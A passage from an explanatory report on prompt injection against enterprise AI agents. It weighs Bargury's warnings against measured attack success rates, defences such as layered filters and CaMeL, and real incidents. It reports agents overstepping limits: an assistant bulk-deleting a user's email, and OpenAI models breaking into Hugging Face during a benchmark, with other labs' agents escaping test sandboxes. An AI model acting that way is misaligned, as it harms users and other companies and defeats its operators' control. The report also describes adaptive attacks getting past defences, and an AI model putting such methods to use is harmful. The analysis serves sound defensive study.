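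The same results support Bargury's point about persistence, since the success rate rose from under 5% to well over half with repeated attempts. But they also show that the formula in the worked example overestimates the risk from long attacks. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give the attacker about a 38% chance after ten attempts, which is close to the measured figure, and about 99% after a hundred, which is far above it. Some targets evidently resisted all hundred attempts. The test used attacks chosen for their strength, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse.

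Defences also tend to do better in their inventors' tests than against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The group adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

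Another reply to Bargury is that nobody has to rely on one filter. Paul, Weiss' *Recent Discussions of Agentic Security* discusses a Google paper on layered defences for agents. Suppose Dana's company adds a second filter that also misses 1% of attacks. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, and an attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 1% chance of success. If every message that gets past one filter also gets past the other, the second filter adds nothing and the chance stays at 63%. Two filters built on similar language models are likely to share some mistakes. The ten mechanisms in Microsoft 365 Copilot did not stop Bargury's attacks in 2024. A filter and a rule in code are a better pair, because wording that gets past the filter has no effect on the rule.

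### Designing the system around an unreliable model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that develops the idea behind Bargury's proposal for Copilot in much more detail. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails and documents and extracts the facts that the program needs, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks that record against the company's rules before every action. If Dana asks the agent to send a contract to the address in a customer's email, the record shows that the address came from outside the company, so the software can refuse or ask her first.

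Bargury says that nobody can trace data through a language model. This system avoids that problem by tracing the data outside the model. The defence reduced performance less than his comparison with surgery suggests. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and travel, the system completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

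Seven percentage points may be a low estimate for a real company. Someone has to write and update the rules, and the design is a poor fit for tasks where the next step depends on the contents of an email, such as "do whatever the client asks for in this message". A stranger's text can also still make an answer false, so an employee would need to check a supplier's bank details some other way before paying.

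## How does he describe company adoption, and have his warnings come true?

A design like CaMeL suits a company that runs one agent and controls how it works. In his interviews, Bargury describes companies in a messier position. They adopt AI at the speed of startups, he said in June 2025 (Smith, 2025, *AI Agent & Copilot Podcast*). A large company often starts by building its own platform, the software on which employees create and run agents. It then finds it can't keep up with Microsoft or OpenAI and buys their products as well. Bargury said large companies end up with "at least like six or seven" platforms.

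If Dana's company has seven platforms and writes a rule on one to stop agents from emailing contracts to strangers, the other six still lack that rule. Agents can also pass work to one another. Bargury told Smith that two standards for connecting agents lacked authentication and access control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent links them to other agents. Without authentication, a finance agent asked for a customer's payment history can't check whether the request came from Dana's agent or an impostor. Bargury still expected both standards to make agents more productive.

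His figure of six or seven is an impression, not a survey result, and the companies he meets are probably keener on agents than most. The security company CrowdStrike detects more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' computers, according to VentureBeat (2026). That supports his description of variety, but the total includes chatbots and covers all of CrowdStrike's customers, so it can't be used to work out an average per company.

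In March 2025, Bargury said that an outsider can send an employee an email or a Teams message, and this "ends up being internal data" (Security Magazine, *Prioritizing security while adopting AI agents*, 2025). An agent then reads it alongside messages from colleagues, as in Dana's inbox. An attacker who gains control this way turns the agent into "an agent of chaos", he said.

### Why he still wants companies to use agents

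Bargury warns companies about agents but does not tell them to give them up. In a statement that OWASP published in support of its list of risks for agents, he wrote, "Agents are how AI becomes impactful in the enterprise", but added that their failures "can be catastrophic". According to the notes for a May 2025 interview, Techstrong TV's *Securing AI Agents Everywhere with Zenity's Michael Bargury*, companies can use agents "to get more done, securely". That same month, Zenity announced a partnership with Microsoft to build Zenity's security features into Copilot Studio, less than a year after Bargury had shown how agents made with that product could leak data.

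Bargury opens *A Safer Future with Agents*, his essay on Zenity's blog from about early August 2026, with "We built agents to act on their own". He then remarks that people are "somehow surprised when they do".

This position also suits his business, since a company that gave up agents would have nothing for Zenity to protect. He may well be right that agents are both useful and dangerous, but a company deciding whether to use them should also ask someone who doesn't sell protection for them.

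### "It's the '90s all over again"

At Black Hat in August 2025, Bargury compared companies' adoption of AI agents to the 1990s, when companies rushed to connect their systems to the web and learned to secure them afterwards. He added with a smile, "So many opportunities", meaning opportunities for hackers.

Two researchers from Kudelski Security, Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet, drew the same comparison at the conference a day later. They had found a flaw in CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews programmers' code, and used it to steal private keys. CodeRabbit had since fixed the flaw. Hamiel blamed poor security habits among the makers of AI tools. He also argued that people mistakenly give AI access to everything because they expect it to do anything.

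The comparison gives companies no reason to avoid agents altogether, since the web became safe enough for banking and shopping, but it does suggest that early adopters will bear more of the losses. It understates vendors' efforts, since some now pay outsiders to find flaws, as OpenAI and Microsoft paid Zenity's team. It may overstate how well the problem can be fixed, because programmers had a reliable fix for SQL injection but have none for prompt injection.

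In October 2025, The Register reported Bargury's admission that people in the field "don't really know what we're doing". The page on his site for a talk he gave that month, *Make Real Progress In Security From AI* (mbgsec, 2025), links to early attempts by OpenAI and Microsoft at "solving" prompt injection (the quotation marks are his).

### What exactly did he predict?

In the published notes and quotations from his interviews, Bargury does not forecast when attacks on companies' agents will happen, how many there will be or what share of companies they will affect, although his talks can leave the impression that he has predicted a wave of them. In his earliest dated warning, the "agent of chaos" remark of March 2025, he described what happens if an attacker takes control, but not how often attackers will. In June 2025 he listed "agents going rogue" among the new risks.

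The closest thing to a prediction is a line in the notes to the YAAP podcast's *The Call Is Coming From Inside the Agent*, which advises developers to "build like it will go rogue—because one day it will". The wording is the podcast's rather than Bargury's, and it gives no date. In August 2025, Bargury reposted his own verdict that AI products had changed but were not better. He added, "Let's see where we land next year..?", but did not predict the answer.

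It is therefore fairer to treat his statements as a general warning, which events can make more or less believable but can't prove wrong on a particular day. An agent may also "go rogue" either because a criminal has taken it over or because it does something its owner didn't want without outside interference. The second happens so easily that almost any year would confirm the warning. Bargury demonstrates takeovers on stage, so the direct test is whether criminals have taken over agents that companies really use.

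In August 2026, others in the industry still described attacks on agents as a future problem. "We're going to see agents as the victim", Dave Gerry told a reporter at Black Hat, according to Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*. Gerry runs Bugcrowd, which organises outside hackers to test companies' security, and he expected agents to become the most common way into a company. Axios pointed out that many of the incidents so far involved agents acting in unintended ways, with no hacker involved.

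### Agents hijacked by criminals

On 22 February 2026, someone using the name "fluffyduck" offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000 in cryptocurrency on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. Simonovich (2026), in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*, reported the offer three days later for Cato Networks, a network security company. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It had stored his conversations about his family and finances, along with keys to a share-trading account, in unencrypted files. The buyer would also get the database of his company, a small firm that installs industrial robots.

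This is a real criminal offer, but it is weak evidence for Bargury's warning. The seller had joined the forum that month and had no reputation there, so the offer may have been exaggerated. Simonovich does not say how the seller broke into the computer or whether anyone paid. VentureBeat later wrote that a security team had discovered the breach, without saying when or how. Simonovich describes the access as running "through a compromised AI personal assistant" and calls the assistant a backdoor in his title, which suggests that it was the way in. But he does not show how anyone compromised it. An intruder who got into the computer another way could have read the files without manipulating the assistant.

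The wider figures on OpenClaw need similar care. Simonovich counted more than 45,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach, and a colleague found almost half a million on 24 March. Reachable installations are easier to attack, but that doesn't mean they have been attacked. Both articles also cite a figure of more than 30,000 from the security ratings company Bitsight, but Simonovich lists these installations as "actively compromised", while VentureBeat lists them as exposed and carrying security risks. Simonovich's description would mean that criminals had taken over agents on a large scale, so VentureBeat's is safer unless Bitsight has evidence of theft from each installation.

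Malicious add-ons are better evidence that criminals are going after agents. By mid-February the security firm Koi had found 824 of them on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, and traced 335 to a single campaign. In October 2025, mbgsec had already linked to a case of malware in an MCP connector "observed in the wild", meaning outside a laboratory. These attacks use the agent as a way in, but unlike the zero-click attacks in Bargury's talks, they require the user to install the add-on first. The count of 824 add-ons also doesn't show how many victims there were.

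The Israeli security company Check Point found that its detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed (Check Point Research, *AI Security Report 2026*, 2026). The company treats length as a clue that a prompt injection was hidden in a document or web page, because attackers who use this method tend to write more than those who type into a chat window. On its blog, Check Point concludes that this kind of injection has gone from a proof of concept to an "operational threat".

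The rise probably reflects more attempts, but the figures count detections rather than successful hijacks, and they do not separate criminals from researchers and companies testing their own agents. Some detections could also be false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 500, false alarms alone would reach 0.2%, which equals March's level. They would explain the later rise only if the detector or the material it scanned had changed, for instance because customers had begun giving their agents longer documents. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reported in May that researchers had found phishing campaigns that use indirect prompt injection, so at least some of the attempts come from criminals.

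The largest loss was at Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance said on 3 November that the hackers had used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had also tampered with a developer tool. These steps helped them reach the computers of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

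This fits Bargury's warning closely if the hackers planted text that the AI tool obeyed, which is the attack he demonstrates. It fits less well if they logged in with an employee's stolen credentials and gave the tool orders, as they could with any other internal software. Binance's main findings, as these outlets report them, do not show which happened.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. Whatever their method of control, the hackers used a tool inside the company, as Bargury had warned attackers could. But they also spent months deceiving people and tampering with software, so the theft does not show that attackers can do this just by emailing an agent.

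In none of these cases is it confirmed that an outsider took over a company's agent through text alone and that serious harm followed. That doesn't prove that no such attack has happened. A hijacked agent uses access it already has, so its actions can look normal in the records, and a victim may blame an employee's mistake or never notice. Rock Lambros makes a version of this argument in a post on Zenity's blog, warning in the title that "no evidence of manipulation" does not mean "no incident". The argument is sound, but it makes the warning very hard to disprove, because a year without hijacks and a year of unnoticed ones would leave similar records. To tell them apart, companies would have to log what their agents read as well as what they did, and investigators would have to publish their findings.

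### Criminals using agents as tools

The evidence is much stronger that criminals use their own agents to attack ordinary systems. According to Check Point Research, one person used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and run more than 5,000 automated commands.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about programs that security testers wrote to let an AI agent search for weaknesses and try to break in. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers now run these programs on cheap open models or on access they buy from illegal resellers. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They are also noisy,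 so they are easy to detect for now.

The agency gave no count of the attacks in the passages Martin quotes, so the size of the rise is unclear. It said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used to get in was new, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

These attacks don't test Bargury's warning, because the agent belongs to the attacker and the victim may not use AI at all. But a company that leaves old passwords and unpatched servers in place probably faces more danger from them than from prompt injection, and should spend money on fixing them first. The agency says that AI can find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes. A forgotten agent that anyone on the internet can talk to is the same sort of target, so a company's own agents can also expose it to these attacks.

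### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw when it suddenly began deleting her email in bulk, according to Krebs on Security (2026). No outsider had sent the agent instructions.

A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and they were looking for information that would help them complete the test. On the way, they used a sandbox, a space for running untrusted code, hosted by another company, Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that a customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (*Second OpenAI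 agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, 2026).

Bargury mentions this test at the start of *A Safer Future with Agents*. It supports his broader point that companies give agents freedom to act and then fail to plan for how the agents will use it, but not his warning about hijacking, since the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set. That task, solving hacking problems, was also unusual, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent doing office work would break into another company.

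OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as models get better at hacking, according to *Houdini, Meet AI Agents* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also had agents break out of their test environments. Security specialists at Black Hat told Axios that such escapes were not new, and that they were surprised by how late the labs had noticed them and how poorly the labs could monitor them.

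The Hugging Face case also raises a problem for the hard boundaries Bargury recommends, because a boundary set in code holds only until someone finds a software bug. Lewis Silkin notes that the models found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. If an agent can find such bugs by itself, the company may have to repair the boundary while the agent is still running.
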